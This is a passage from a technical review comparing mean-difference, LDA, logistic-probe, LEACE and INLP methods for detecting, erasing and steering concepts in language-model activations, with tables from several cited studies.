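The two studies agree on the plain mean difference but conflict on LDA. In Cho and colleagues' tests, LDA scored below the standardised mean difference on all nine models and reached only 0.549 on GPT-2. The number of examples may explain the conflict. Without a penalty, LDA does worst when there are about as many training examples as dimensions, because the estimated covariance then has some variances close to zero, and their inverses are very large. Cho and colleagues used 640 to 1,280 examples per data set, and the three GPT-2 models, whose activations have 768 to 1,280 dimensions, had the three lowest LDA scores. Henry had far fewer examples than dimensions. Neither study tested this explanation, and Henry's concepts were also much easier to detect.

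### Five hundred concepts at a time

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection on a much larger scale, with 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of them positive. Methods that use activations, such as difference-of-means, detected concepts best. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive.

This benchmark's task differs from those in the other two studies. In training, every token in a positive text counts as positive, including the many unrelated to the concept. At test time, a text's score is its highest token score. A direction can therefore do well if it responds strongly to one relevant word, as long as irrelevant words don't score higher.

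GPT-4o mini wrote the positive texts and the Gemma model under study wrote the ordinary negatives, so both the probe and the mean difference could partly learn to distinguish the two models' prose. The test set adds hard negatives, in which GPT-4o mini uses a word related to the concept in another sense. A direction that mostly detected the author would rank these texts too high. Because training contains no hard negatives, Wu and colleagues' test already measures detection under a mild distribution shift.

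### Data from a different source

A probe might lose its advantage on new data because it cancels noise by relying on correlations in the training activations, and those correlations may not hold elsewhere. In the two-coordinate example, the Fisher direction (1, −0.8) has an AUROC of 0.99 when the correlation is 0.8. Its AUROC falls to 0.87 if the correlation is zero in the new data, and to 0.80 if the correlation is −0.8. The mean difference has an AUROC of 0.92 in all three cases because it ignores the second coordinate.

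But in the earlier example where most true statements were about sport, a probe may transfer better to other topics, because the mean difference leaned more towards sport than the probe did when truth was easy to read from the activations. Which method generalises better therefore depends on what changes between the data sets.

The claim that the mean difference generalises best comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* by Alex Mallen and Nora Belrose (2023). They fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then tested whether probes could still find the right answer in those contexts. The mean difference generalised best in the first version of the paper. In a later version with more data sets, logistic regression on contrast pairs (the same question with two different answers) ranked first, so the original finding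 only weakly supports a general rule.

Cho and colleagues provide an indirect test on newer models. They trained probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on three other question sets. In Qwen2-7B, they compared a probe on all 3,584 dimensions with one on five PLS coordinates.

| Test data | AUROC, all dimensions | AUROC, five PLS coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.47 | 0.61 |
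| FEVER (fact checking) | 0.69 | 0.79 |

PLS regression gives the mean difference with one component and the least-squares probe with enough components. Using five components therefore moves the probe towards the mean difference, and this improved transfer on all three data sets. This fits the 2023 finding, but Cho and colleagues report no transfer scores for the plain mean difference, so reducing to one component might have made transfer worse.

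Even with five coordinates, transfer was poor. Across eight models, the average AUROC on the three data sets ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. On a fourth, HaluEval, directions from TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47, so they tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. A probe trained on HaluEval itself reached about 0.99. The cosine between the TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions was 0.08 in absolute value, but that doesn't guarantee an AUROC near 0.5, because AUROC depends on how far apart the class means are relative to the noise along the direction, and cosine similarity ignores the noise.

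Training on several data sets at once helped much more than reducing the dimensions. With joint training, average AUROC on a data set left out of training rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models. Mistral-7B improved from 0.39 to 0.81. The three GPT-2 models gained at most 0.05. Because all the small models were also base models, Cho and colleagues can't say whether size or instruction tuning made the difference. A feature that correlates with correct answers in one data set but not in the others becomes less useful when a probe has to fit them all. The same reasoning applies to a difference of means computed on pooled data, though they didn't test one.

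A detector also has to work on answers that the model itself produces. Researchers usually test it by giving the model an answer written by someone else and reading the activation at the end of that answer. On multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, Cho and colleagues' two-centroid detector, applied to Qwen2-7B's activations, scored 0.957 on supplied answers and 0.688 on answers that Qwen2-7B chose. That drop of 0.27 is far larger than the average gap between estimators in any of these studies.

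Testing a direction at a different token from the one it was trained on can reduce accuracy just as much. Balp-Straffon and colleagues studied prompts in which the system message and the user give contradictory instructions, and predicted which instruction the model would follow. They trained the covariance-corrected mean difference at the end of the system message and tested it at other tokens in Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b. Balanced accuracy was between 0.47 and 0.53, which is close to chance.

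Only one of the recent tests, by Wu and colleagues, scores a mean difference and a trained probe on the same shifted data, and the shift is mild. A direct test would fit both methods to one data set, use that data set to choose their layers and penalties, and then score them on several others without further changes.

### What a surface baseline can predict

A high score on new data may have little to do with the concept if something simpler predicts the label. Cho and colleagues found that answer length alone gave an AUROC of only 0.54, so it explains little of their result. Wu and colleagues include, for comparison, a classifier that uses only word counts.

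The simpler explanation is a serious alternative in the study by Balp-Straffon and colleagues, because some instructions are much easier for a user to override than others, so the type of conflict helps to predict the outcome. They trained a classifier on the prompt's metadata alone, meaning the type of conflict, the style of each message and which side gave which instruction. The table gives balanced accuracy for that classifier and for each direction at its best layer.

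| Model | Metadata only | Mean difference | Logistic regression | Corrected mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The plain mean difference scores about one point higher than the metadata classifier in Llama and no higher in the other two models, although it looks like a decent detector when compared with chance (0.50). It may still detect more than the type of conflict, because the two classifiers may be right about different prompts. A stricter test would measure accuracy separately within each type, where knowing the type can't help.

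Balp-Straffon and colleagues ran tests within broader categories of instruction for Qwen2.5 and gpt-oss. Even the corrected mean difference averaged only 0.68 for Qwen2.5 and 0.65 for gpt-oss when they trained and tested it on the same category, and 0.50 and 0.56 when they tested it on a different one. Much of the accuracy on pooled data may therefore come from differences between categories, although smaller training sets could also have lowered these scores.

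Another weakness is that the best scores for Qwen2.5 and gpt-oss come from activations in the model's response, while the metadata baseline describes only the prompt and is therefore too weak a comparison. Balp-Straffon and colleagues took Qwen's 0.95 from the last token of the response, when the model had already followed one instruction or the other. A program assigns the labels by reading the response, so a classifier with access to the same text could in principle be perfect. The best score for gpt-oss comes from the first token of the response. Llama's scores come from the last token of the prompt, so they measure how well the model's behavior can be predicted before it responds.

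Balp-Straffon and colleagues also shuffled the labels at random, and accuracy fell to between 0.494 and 0.498. Shuffling checks for leaks between training and test data. It can't detect a probe that responds to the type of conflict, because shuffled labels are unrelated to the type too.

The control task is designed to detect memorising by giving each word a random label that stays the same in the training and test data. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced it in 2019 for probes of grammar. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe with 97% accuracy on parts of speech and 92% on random word labels has a selectivity of only five points, so most of its accuracy could come from memorising.

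For conflicting instructions, a control task could assign a random outcome to each of the 82 combinations of conflict type and direction, and use that outcome for every prompt with that combination. A method that scored well on this task would be able to recognise the combinations. Each estimator needs its own control score, because logistic regression can fit 82 arbitrary outcomes more easily than difference of means can. Comparing raw accuracies may therefore overstate the probe's advantage.

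### What a layer curve can locate

Researchers often repeat a detection test at every layer and plot the scores, but the layer with the highest score can depend on the method. On the same task in Llama 3.1 8B, Balp-Straffon and colleagues found the highest accuracy at layer 14 for the mean difference, layer 20 for logistic regression and layer 26 for the corrected mean difference. A peak alone therefore does not show where the conflict is resolved in the model.

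Changes in the noise alone can produce such a disagreement. Suppose truth shifts the mean activation by (2, 0) at both an early and a late layer. At the early layer, the two coordinates have independent noise with variance 1, and every method has an AUROC of 0.92. At the late layer, the noise has variance 4 in each coordinate and a correlation of 0.95 between them. The AUROC of the mean difference falls to 0.76, while that of the Fisher direction rises to 0.99 because it can use the correlation to cancel most of the noise.

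A curve of scores by layer also can't show when a model computes a concept, because each layer adds its output to a running total that passes to later layers. A feature that layer 8 writes may stay readable until layer 30, and its score may peak at layer 20 only because other variation has faded by then. In early layers, a probe may read the label from the words of the prompt before the model has computed the concept.

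A concept may need a different direction at each layer, even when detection scores are high at both. Henry divided each model's layers into stretches around the peaks in class separation and compared the difference-of-means directions at the start and end of each stretch. Their average absolute cosine similarity was 0.285. At the peak layer in seven models, directions computed separately from two halves of the data had an average cosine similarity of 0.970, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole change. However, Henry didn't repeat this split-half comparison at the start of a stretch, where estimates are noisier.

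Henry's results don't clearly support an initial hypothesis that the best place to take a direction is the "handoff" layer, just after the mean difference stops turning. The AUROC of the mean difference at the handoff layer and at the peak didn't differ by more than sampling error could explain. Projecting out the direction at handoff layers reduced the final separation between classes more than at the peaks in 341 of 493 combinations of model and concept, but handoff layers are also deeper. Compared with the same number of other layers at similar depth, handoff layers did better in 263 of the 493 (53%), which is consistent with chance.

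The choice of layer may not be repeatable. When Henry split the pairs in half and picked a handoff layer from each half, the two layers matched in only 55% of cases. A claim about a single layer therefore needs the same split-half check as a claim about a direction, and a claim about a range of layers is often easier to defend.

The choice of layer can also affect scores more than the choice of method. In one model that Cho and colleagues examined, the AUROC of a probe on five PLS coordinates rose from 0.52 at the first layer to 0.92 at layer 23. Henry avoided this problem by comparing the methods at the same layer, though the result could differ at another layer. Letting each method use its own best layer instead measures how well it can detect the concept when it isn't restricted to one layer. That comparison is fair only if researchers choose the layers using data separate from the test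 data, because the highest of 32 noisy scores tends to overestimate how well a method performs.

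## How much of the concept remains outside each subspace

A classifier may predict gender from one direction with 99% accuracy, yet removing that direction may barely reduce the accuracy of a new classifier trained on what remains. Interpreting a detection score therefore also requires the new classifier's accuracy, called leakage.

### Four measurements and three data sets

Naowarat and colleagues measure leakage, retention (the accuracy inside the subspace), and two quantities that involve a second concept. Purity is the error rate in predicting the second concept from inside the subspace, so high purity means the subspace contains little information about it. Interference is the error rate in predicting the second concept after the subspace is removed, so low interference means the removal took away little information about it.

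They used three separate data sets to estimate the subspace, train the classifiers and score them. Many earlier studies estimated the subspace and trained the classifiers on the same examples, which can make a removal look more complete than it is.

The text experiment uses BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words. The inputs are the short biographies, each labeled with one of 28 professions and one of two genders. BERT turns each biography into one activation, taken at a marker token. For the gender subspaces, the second concept is profession. All figures are percentages.

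| Gender subspace from | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
| LDA | 99.3 | 99.0 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Centroids | 99.2 | 58.2 | 68.3 | 30.5 |
| Label covariance | 99.1 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| Random directions | 60.3 | 99.1 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Best case | 99.1 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 25.3 |

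The best possible retention is the accuracy on full activations, and the best possible leakage is the accuracy of always guessing the more common gender. The five estimators have nearly the same retention, but they fall into two groups on leakage. Removing the logistic regression subspace lowers accuracy from 99.1% to 98.7%, while removing the centroid subspace lowers it to 58.2%, less than five points above always guessing the more common gender.

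Removing the centroid subspace also leads to more errors in predicting profession than removing the label covariance subspace does (30.5% against 26.5%). The extra dimension that uncentred centroids span would explain the difference.

### Why a second probe succeeds

Naowarat and colleagues conclude that BERT's activations contain redundant information about gender, so several different subspaces can have high retention. The phrase "the gender subspace" is therefore misleading, because it suggests there is only one. Findings about the structure of one subspace, such as whether related classes lie close together, may not hold in another from which the concept is just as readable. Naowarat and colleagues recommend checking both retention and leakage before interpreting a subspace's structure.

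A concept can be redundant in this sense without the model storing separate copies of it, because a single shift in the activations can be read from many directions. Suppose gender moves an activation by (3, 1, 0.3), and the three coordinates have independent noise with variances of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Each coordinate alone separates the classes by about three standard deviations. The Fisher direction is (3, 10, 30), which puts the most weight on the coordinate that moves least, because it has the least noise.

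| Removed from the activations | Dimensions left | Accuracy of a new Fisher classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 99.6% |
| One Fisher direction | 2 | 98.0% |
| Two Fisher directions in turn | 1 | 90.8% |
| The mean difference | 2 | 50.0% |

Removing the mean difference erases gender in one step, while removing Fisher directions one after another erases it only when no dimensions are left. A long series of successful probes therefore doesn't show that the class difference occupies many dimensions.

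Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, turned this series of removals into an erasure method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a linear classifier, projects the data onto the classifier's nullspace (the vectors it scores as zero, ignoring its bias term), trains another classifier on the result, and repeats. When they applied INLP to word vectors (fixed lists of numbers, one for each word), a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds. They concluded that dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions span the gender subspace, but the three-coordinate example shows how a single shift could also require many rounds.

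Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that one projection along the mean difference did about as well as 10 to 15 rounds of INLP on the same word vectors. They attribute INLP's need for more rounds to the support vector machine it trained in each one. Like the maximum-margin direction, the machine's weights can be unaffected by where most of each class lies, while the means depend on every point.

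INLP scored better than the mean projection on some tests of gender bias and word similarity. Haghighatkhah and colleagues obtained the same improvements by following the mean projection with random projections. The gains therefore appear to come from deleting many dimensions, regardless of what those dimensions contain, and are not evidence of further gender directions.

A few extreme points can still pull a class mean away from most of its class. Removing the mean difference may then leave most points easy to classify. Haghighatkhah and colleagues propose a many-dimensional version of the median as a remedy, but finding it exactly takes too much computation in spaces of this size.

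### Equal means and the LEACE projection

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a constant is the best linear predictor of a concept under every convex loss if and only if all classes have the same mean activation. In this sense, activations contain no linear information about a concept exactly when the class means are equal.

One half of the proof extends the earlier Jensen's inequality argument to any number of classes. If all the class centroids coincide, no linear predictor can do better than a constant predictor.

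For the other half, start with a predictor that gives each class k a probability equal to its share of the examples, πₖ. The slope of the cross-entropy loss (the multiclass logistic loss) with respect to the weight vector wₖ is

−πₖ(μₖ − μ)

This is the negative of column k of the label covariance. If any centroid differs from the overall mean, a small step in that class's weights lowers the loss. A linear eraser must therefore map every column of the label covariance to zero.

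Many projections meet this condition. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, as measured by average squared distance. It works in four steps:

1. Subtract the overall mean μ from the activation.
2. Multiply by W, the inverse square root of the total covariance Σ_T. This whitens the data, meaning that every direction now has variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated.
3. Multiply the label covariance by W too, and project the whitened activation at right angles onto the span of the resulting columns.
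4. Undo the whitening and subtract the result from the original activation.

If Σ_T has no inverse, LEACE uses the pseudoinverse, which inverts it only along directions in which the data vary. For K classes, the projection removes at most K − 1 dimensions. Belrose and colleagues compared LEACE with INLP by erasing 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds, and a classifier could still beat the majority baseline afterward.

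For two classes, the four steps reduce to

x − Δ · [ΔᵀΣ_T⁻¹(x − μ)] / [ΔᵀΣ_T⁻¹Δ]

The fraction is a rescaled Fisher score, so this applies the earlier rule of measuring with the filter and subtracting along the pattern. An orthogonal projection also moves the activation along Δ, but uses the plain dot product with Δ to set the distance. LEACE's projection is called oblique because it moves activations onto a plane that is generally not perpendicular to Δ.

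### Why centroids lost gender after fine-tuning

The strongest evidence against centroids comes from BERT models fine-tuned to predict professions. Naowarat and colleagues averaged their results over five such models with different random seeds.

| Gender subspace from | Retention | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 96.9 | 92.7 |
| LDA | 95.9 | 94.1 |
| Centroids | 73.6 | 66.6 |
| Label covariance | 72.9 | 67.8 |
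| LEACE | 95.9 | 68.5 |
| Random directions | 55.3 | 96.1 |
| Best case | 96.1 | 53.5 |

The centroid subspace now loses over 20 points of accuracy, while LEACE loses almost none. The two-class formula shows that everything LEACE removes lies along Δ, the line that the label covariance spans. Both methods therefore use the same line, and the gap between 72.9% and 95.9% comes from how each method places activations on it.

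An orthogonal projection uses the plain score Δ · x, while LEACE uses the less noisy Fisher score. In the earlier two-coordinate example, using the Fisher score raises the AUROC inside the subspace from 0.92 to 0.99. By the same reasoning, LEACE's retention should equal LDA's, and the two agree to within 0.1 points in all six of the paper's comparisons.

After either LEACE or an orthogonal removal of Δ, any linear score on what remains has weights perpendicular to Δ in the original space. A linear classifier can therefore choose from the same scores in both cases, apart from the effect of a penalty on its weights. This fits the leakage figures for LEACE and the label covariance, which differ by at most 0.7 points across the same six comparisons.

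So the poor retention after fine-tuning is evidence against using the mean difference to read gender, but it isn't evidence that gender shifts the activations along some other line. Anyone reporting retention should also state which projection they used, because the same line gives very different results under different projections.

The choice of projection also affects how much other information is lost when a concept is removed. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of the LLaMA and Pythia language models. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the prediction loss was 0.69 bits per byte both without intervention and after removing random subspaces of the same size. It rose to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, an earlier method that uses an orthogonal projection to remove the label covariance. SAL also omits the correction for the overall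 mean, so the angle of the projection may not explain the whole gap.

### Random subspaces and professions

A large enough subspace can retain a concept by chance, so retention should be compared with that of random directions. The next table gives the results for the 28 professions in the original BERT, with gender as the second concept. The figures for random directions are averages over five subspaces.

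| Profession subspace from | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| LDA | 76.0 | 63.0 | 26.6 | 0.8 |
| Centroids | 72.2 | 29.8 | 0.8 | 14.8 |
| LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
| Random directions | 53.4 | 74.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Best case | 74.7 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 0.9 |

Random directions retain 53.4% accuracy, well above the 30.0% from always guessing the most common profession. After fine-tuning, they retain 84.1%, the same as the full activations. Centroids retain 84.5% in the fine-tuned models and logistic regression 84.7%, so high retention in those models is no evidence that either method has found a better subspace than a random one. Leakage still distinguishes the centroids, at 37.9%, from logistic regression, at 84.1%, and random directions, at 84.2%.

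The profession results also show that removing a concept by its centroids can remove information about another concept. Gender can be read inside the centroid subspace with only 0.8% errors, and removing that subspace raises the error rate for gender from 0.9% to 14.8%. This is probably because men and women are unevenly spread across professions, so the average nurse and the average surgeon differ in gender as well as in job. The centroids then include part of the gender shift, just as the mean difference for truth included topic in the earlier example about sport.

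Logistic regression interferes less with gender (0.8%) but leaves profession 63.8% readable, and low interference is an advantage only if the removal has worked.

### Why removal is less complete on new data

LEACE makes the class means equal on the examples used to fit it. On those examples, a fully trained logistic probe gives every activation the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that LEACE's construction guarantees this result, so it is not evidence about new data.

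Sampling error is one reason why the guarantee fails. The estimated mean difference is slightly off, so removing it leaves a small part of the true one. Suppose the classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, and let D be the distance between their true means in within-class standard deviations along the Fisher direction. In d dimensions, sampling error adds about

E = d(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)

to the squared length of the estimated difference on the same scale. If a new linear classifier has plenty of fresh data, the squared separation it can still find is about

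D²E / (D² + E)

When the concept is clear, D² is much larger than E and the result is close to E, so the leakage depends mainly on the number of dimensions and examples. For two equal classes that start six standard deviations apart in 4,096 dimensions, the formula gives the following results.

| Examples per class used to fit the eraser | Accuracy of a new classifier after removal |
|---|---|
| 500 | 95% |
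| 5,000 | 73% |
| 50,000 | 58% |

Accuracy before removal would be 99.9%. The same figures apply to LEACE and to orthogonal removal of the mean difference, because both leave the same linear scores. So even an eraser fitted on 10,000 examples can leave a good deal of the concept in a large model's activations. A researcher who finds leakage after such a removal should repeat the test with more examples before concluding that the concept has a second location.

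The guarantee can also fail because the new data contain different classes. Naowarat and colleagues tested this in layer 11 of HuBERT, a speech model. They estimated subspaces for 39 speech sounds and for 40 speakers, then tested them on recordings of 40 other people. Each cell gives retention followed by leakage.

| Subspace from | Speech sounds | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 87.0 / 85.6 | 47.3 / 63.0 |
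| Centroids | 76.6 / 29.6 | 18.1 / 54.3 |
| LEACE | 82.6 / 29.6 | 48.9 / 54.4 |
| Random directions | 57.9 / 87.6 | 7.5 / 77.4 |
| Best case | 87.8 / 7.8 | 79.9 / 2.7 |

The results for speech sounds resemble those for BERT, though even after LEACE, a classifier scores about 22 points above guessing. No method found a subspace that contains speaker identity. The centroids of 40 people span the differences among those people, but 40 new voices can differ in other ways. When the researchers used the same recordings to fit LEACE and to train the test classifier, the classifier did no better than guessing, as the theorem requires.

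Estimating the subspace from 1,172 speakers instead of 40 lowered LEACE's leakage to 39.7% with 40 dimensions and to 6.9% with 500. With 500 dimensions, however, the "speaker" subspace was no longer specific to speakers, because a classifier could also identify about 70% of speech sounds from inside it.

### What can survive equal means

Equal means across a whole data set can hide differences within groups. Suppose a woman's biography shifts the activation by v compared with a man's, a nurse's shifts it by g compared with other professions, and 80% of the women but only 20% of the men are nurses. The mean difference between women and men is then v + 0.6g. After a perfect linear removal, every linear score r that remains satisfies

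r · v = −0.6(r · g)

A score that rises by 1 for nurses must therefore fall by 0.6 for women when profession stays the same. The two effects cancel over the whole data set, but among nurses alone the score still differs by gender. He and colleagues prove more generally that when two binary concepts are associated, no eraser can equalise the means for one of them both overall and within each class of the other without also removing all linear information about that other concept.

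In tests of LEACE on four vision models with 85 pairs of facial attributes, the erased attribute remained detectable within groups in every model. Ravfogel and colleagues had noticed the same problem in 2020 within one profession, nurses. In some experiments, they trained each INLP classifier on a single, randomly chosen profession so that the removal would also work within professions.

Nonlinear classifiers can use differences between classes other than their means. If two classes both have a mean of 0 but have standard deviations of 1 and 3, no linear score beats a constant. A rule based on distance from zero still classifies about 74% of examples correctly when the classes are equally common. On the word vectors, a small neural network recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy after INLP and 81.6% after the single mean projection.

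The same problem appears in much newer models. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) tested erasure in 13 generative language models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They erased gender, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and safety from middle-layer activations. For each model and concept, they fitted the eraser on 7,200 examples, then trained a new neural network to predict the concept and scored it on another 2,400.

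After LEACE, the network's accuracy still averaged 18 to 19 points above the majority baseline, and it came within half a point of that baseline in only 5 of 39 combinations. After INLP, it was about 14 to 16 points above. The lower accuracy after INLP is not good evidence that classifier weights locate the concept better, because INLP could remove many more directions and its score came from whichever round worked best.

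Avitan and colleagues then added a step that removes the main differences between the two classes' covariance matrices, which reduced average leakage to about 9 points. Much of the information that survived LEACE therefore seems to have been in how the activations vary within each class. Their own method, which repeatedly trains a neural network and edits activations to counter it, reduced leakage to almost zero in most combinations while lowering accuracy on a second concept by at most 3 points.

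*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports similar success on the biographies with a different nonlinear method. Three kinds of nonlinear classifier recovered gender with 54.3% to 56.8% accuracy, against a baseline of 53.7%, while profession could still be recovered with 73% to 75% accuracy.

These tests extend the leakage measurement to stronger classifiers, and Avitan and colleagues extend it to recent generative models. None of this work measures retention or compares a centroid subspace with the weights of a single probe. The evidence that both subspaces retain about 99% of gender, but that only removing the centroid subspace eliminates it, therefore comes from BERT, and the size of the effect may differ in generative models.

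## What happens when activations are changed along each direction

A leakage test measures what information a newly trained classifier can extract from the activations, but the model may not use that information. To find out what the model does use, researchers change its activations while it runs, usually by steering or ablation, and see how its output changes.

### Steering, ablation and side effects

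Steering adds a multiple of a direction u to the activation at some layer, while ablation removes the activation's component along u. Later layers then compute from the changed activation.

Ablation has no strength setting, but it can still move activations much further than is needed to remove the concept. Suppose false statements have an average score of 50 along u and true ones 52. Ablation moves both averages to zero, a shift of about 51, to remove a difference of 2. Setting every score to the overall average of 51 would remove the same difference and move each class average by only 1. So if ablation damages the output, the cause may be the large shift rather than the loss of the concept.

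Steering does have a strength, and a large enough push in almost any direction changes a model's output. A fair comparison of two directions therefore also needs a measure of what each push does to text unrelated to the concept. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities without the push, p₀, and with it, p′:

K = Σ p₀(t) log(p₀(t)/p′(t))

The sum runs over all possible next tokens t, and researchers average K over many neutral sentences. K is zero when the push changes nothing, and for small pushes it grows with the square of the strength. Suppose a push along one direction raises a truthfulness score by 0.6 with K = 0.008, and a push along another raises it by 0.4 with K = 0.002. Halving the first push cuts its K to 0.002 and its effect to about 0.3, so the second direction raises the score more for the same side effect.

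### Two early comparisons

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) steered models towards true answers on TruthfulQA by changing the outputs of attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another. They trained a linear probe on each head's output and selected the heads whose probes were most accurate. At every generated token, they shifted the selected heads' outputs by ασu, where σ is the standard deviation of the activations along the direction u and α sets the strength. The method raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1%.

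For the direction u, Li and colleagues compared the probe's weights with the mean difference. For a push of a given length, adding the weights raises the probe's score the most, but later layers may not use that score. Sadeghi and Becker cite the comparison as evidence that the mean difference can steer better. However, the same α can push farther along one direction than the other. In the earlier two-coordinate example, σ is 1.41 along the mean difference and 0.91 along the Fisher direction, so the push along the mean difference is about 1.55 times as long. Li and colleagues did measure divergence on ordinary web text, and used it to balance truthfulness against other changes in behaviour.

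Marks and Tegmark estimated truth directions on one kind of statement and tested them on another. Each test prompt contained two statements about Spanish words, each labelled TRUE or FALSE, and then a third statement without a label. They shifted the activations at the end of the third statement and measured the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. The normalised indirect effect is the change in this difference divided by the gap between true and false statements when no activations are shifted. It is 0 if the shift had no effect, and 1 if the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labelled true ones, or true statements FALSE as confidently as false ones.

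Each cell gives the effect for the mean difference, followed by the effect for logistic regression.

| Training data | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 / 0.13 | 0.90 / 0.19 | 0.58 / 0.55 | 0.89 / 0.99 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.85 / 0.33 | 0.97 / 0.52 | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.95 / 1.00 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 / 0.28 | 0.79 / 0.27 | 0.67 / 0.61 | 1.01 / 0.96 |
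| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 / 0.07 | 0.53 / 0.13 | 0.66 / 0.54 | 1.03 / 1.02 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 / 0.05 | 0.54 / 0.08 | 0.68 / 0.18 | 0.27 / 0.46 |

The mean difference had the larger effect in 17 of the 20 comparisons, including all ten in the 13-billion-parameter model. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two methods often had similar effects, and logistic regression had the larger effect in three of the five true-to-false tests.

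Marks and Tegmark scaled each push so that, according to its own probe, it turned the average false statement into the average true one. They didn't equalise side effects. For the mean difference, the push is Δ itself. For a logistic probe, it is the projection of Δ onto the probe's direction, so its length is that of Δ times the cosine between the two. If the cosine is 0.4, the push is 40% as long as Δ and covers only 16% of the distance along Δ. Some of the logistic probe's weakness may come from this shorter push.

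Because of the scaling, both pushes raise the logistic probe's score by the same amount, so they would have the same effect if the model's answer depended only on that score. For the cities data in the 13-billion-parameter model, the effects were 0.13 and 0.77, which is evidence that the model doesn't use the probe's weights to extract truth from its activations.

The last row of the table shows that a large effect doesn't identify which concept a direction represents. The training texts for that row make no factual claims, and the two classes differ only in whether the last token is the most likely continuation or the 100th most likely. The mean difference between the classes still had an effect of 0.70 on false statements in the smaller model. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because truth and text probability have a correlation of 0.95 among the Spanish test statements.

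### One family of directions at a fixed side effect

Sadeghi and Becker compared pushes along different directions at an equal side effect in LLaMA 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They used a layer slightly before the middle of each model. For truthfulness, they measured how much a push raised the log-probability of the correct answer to a TruthfulQA question relative to the best false one. For sentiment, they gave the model the first 24 words of a Yelp review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and measured how much a push raised the odds of eight positive words, such as "great", against eight negative ones. They derived the directions from half of the questions and reviews and tested them on the other half.

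Sadeghi and Becker took their directions from the ridge family, which runs from a covariance-corrected direction to the mean difference as λ grows. They tried 13 values of λ between 0.001τ and 1000τ, where τ is the average within-class variance per coordinate, and also tested the mean difference itself. They steered with each direction at six strengths, measured K on 200 Wikipedia sentences, and interpolated to estimate each direction's effect at a fixed K. For the fixed K, they used the value that the mean difference produced with a push 10% as long as the activation, or 1% in Gemma, whose activations are much longer.

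The best detectors had λ near τ and held-out AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference reached only 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best with directions much closer to the mean difference, at λ between 10τ and 316τ. The next table gives steering effects as percentages of the mean difference's effect at the same K. Sadeghi and Becker chose the "best λ" on one part of the test data and measured its effect on another.

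| Concept | Model | λ = τ | λ = τ, matched texts | Best λ | Best λ, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 21 | 29 | 101 | 104 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 25 | 19 | 110 | 108 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 64 | 130 | 107 | 187 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 76 | 22 | 131 | 103 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 79 | 34 | 156 | 131 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 100 | 54 | 127 | 99 |

For truthfulness in the main runs, the best probe had 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect, and no direction steered clearly better than the mean difference. For sentiment, however, the best probe (at λ = 3τ in LLaMA and Qwen) steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% better.

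Much of this exception arose because Sadeghi and Becker estimated the sentiment directions on different texts from the ones they steered on. In the main runs, they estimated the directions from the first 120 words of each review but steered on the shorter prompt. When they estimated the directions from the steering prompts instead, the intermediate direction's gain disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen.

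Matching the texts didn't always help the mean difference. For truthfulness in Gemma, the matched version left out an instruction from the steering prompt, and the mean difference's effect on log-probability fell from 0.56 to 0.19. The direction at λ = τ then steered 30% better than the mean difference. Even so, in all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best detectors were.

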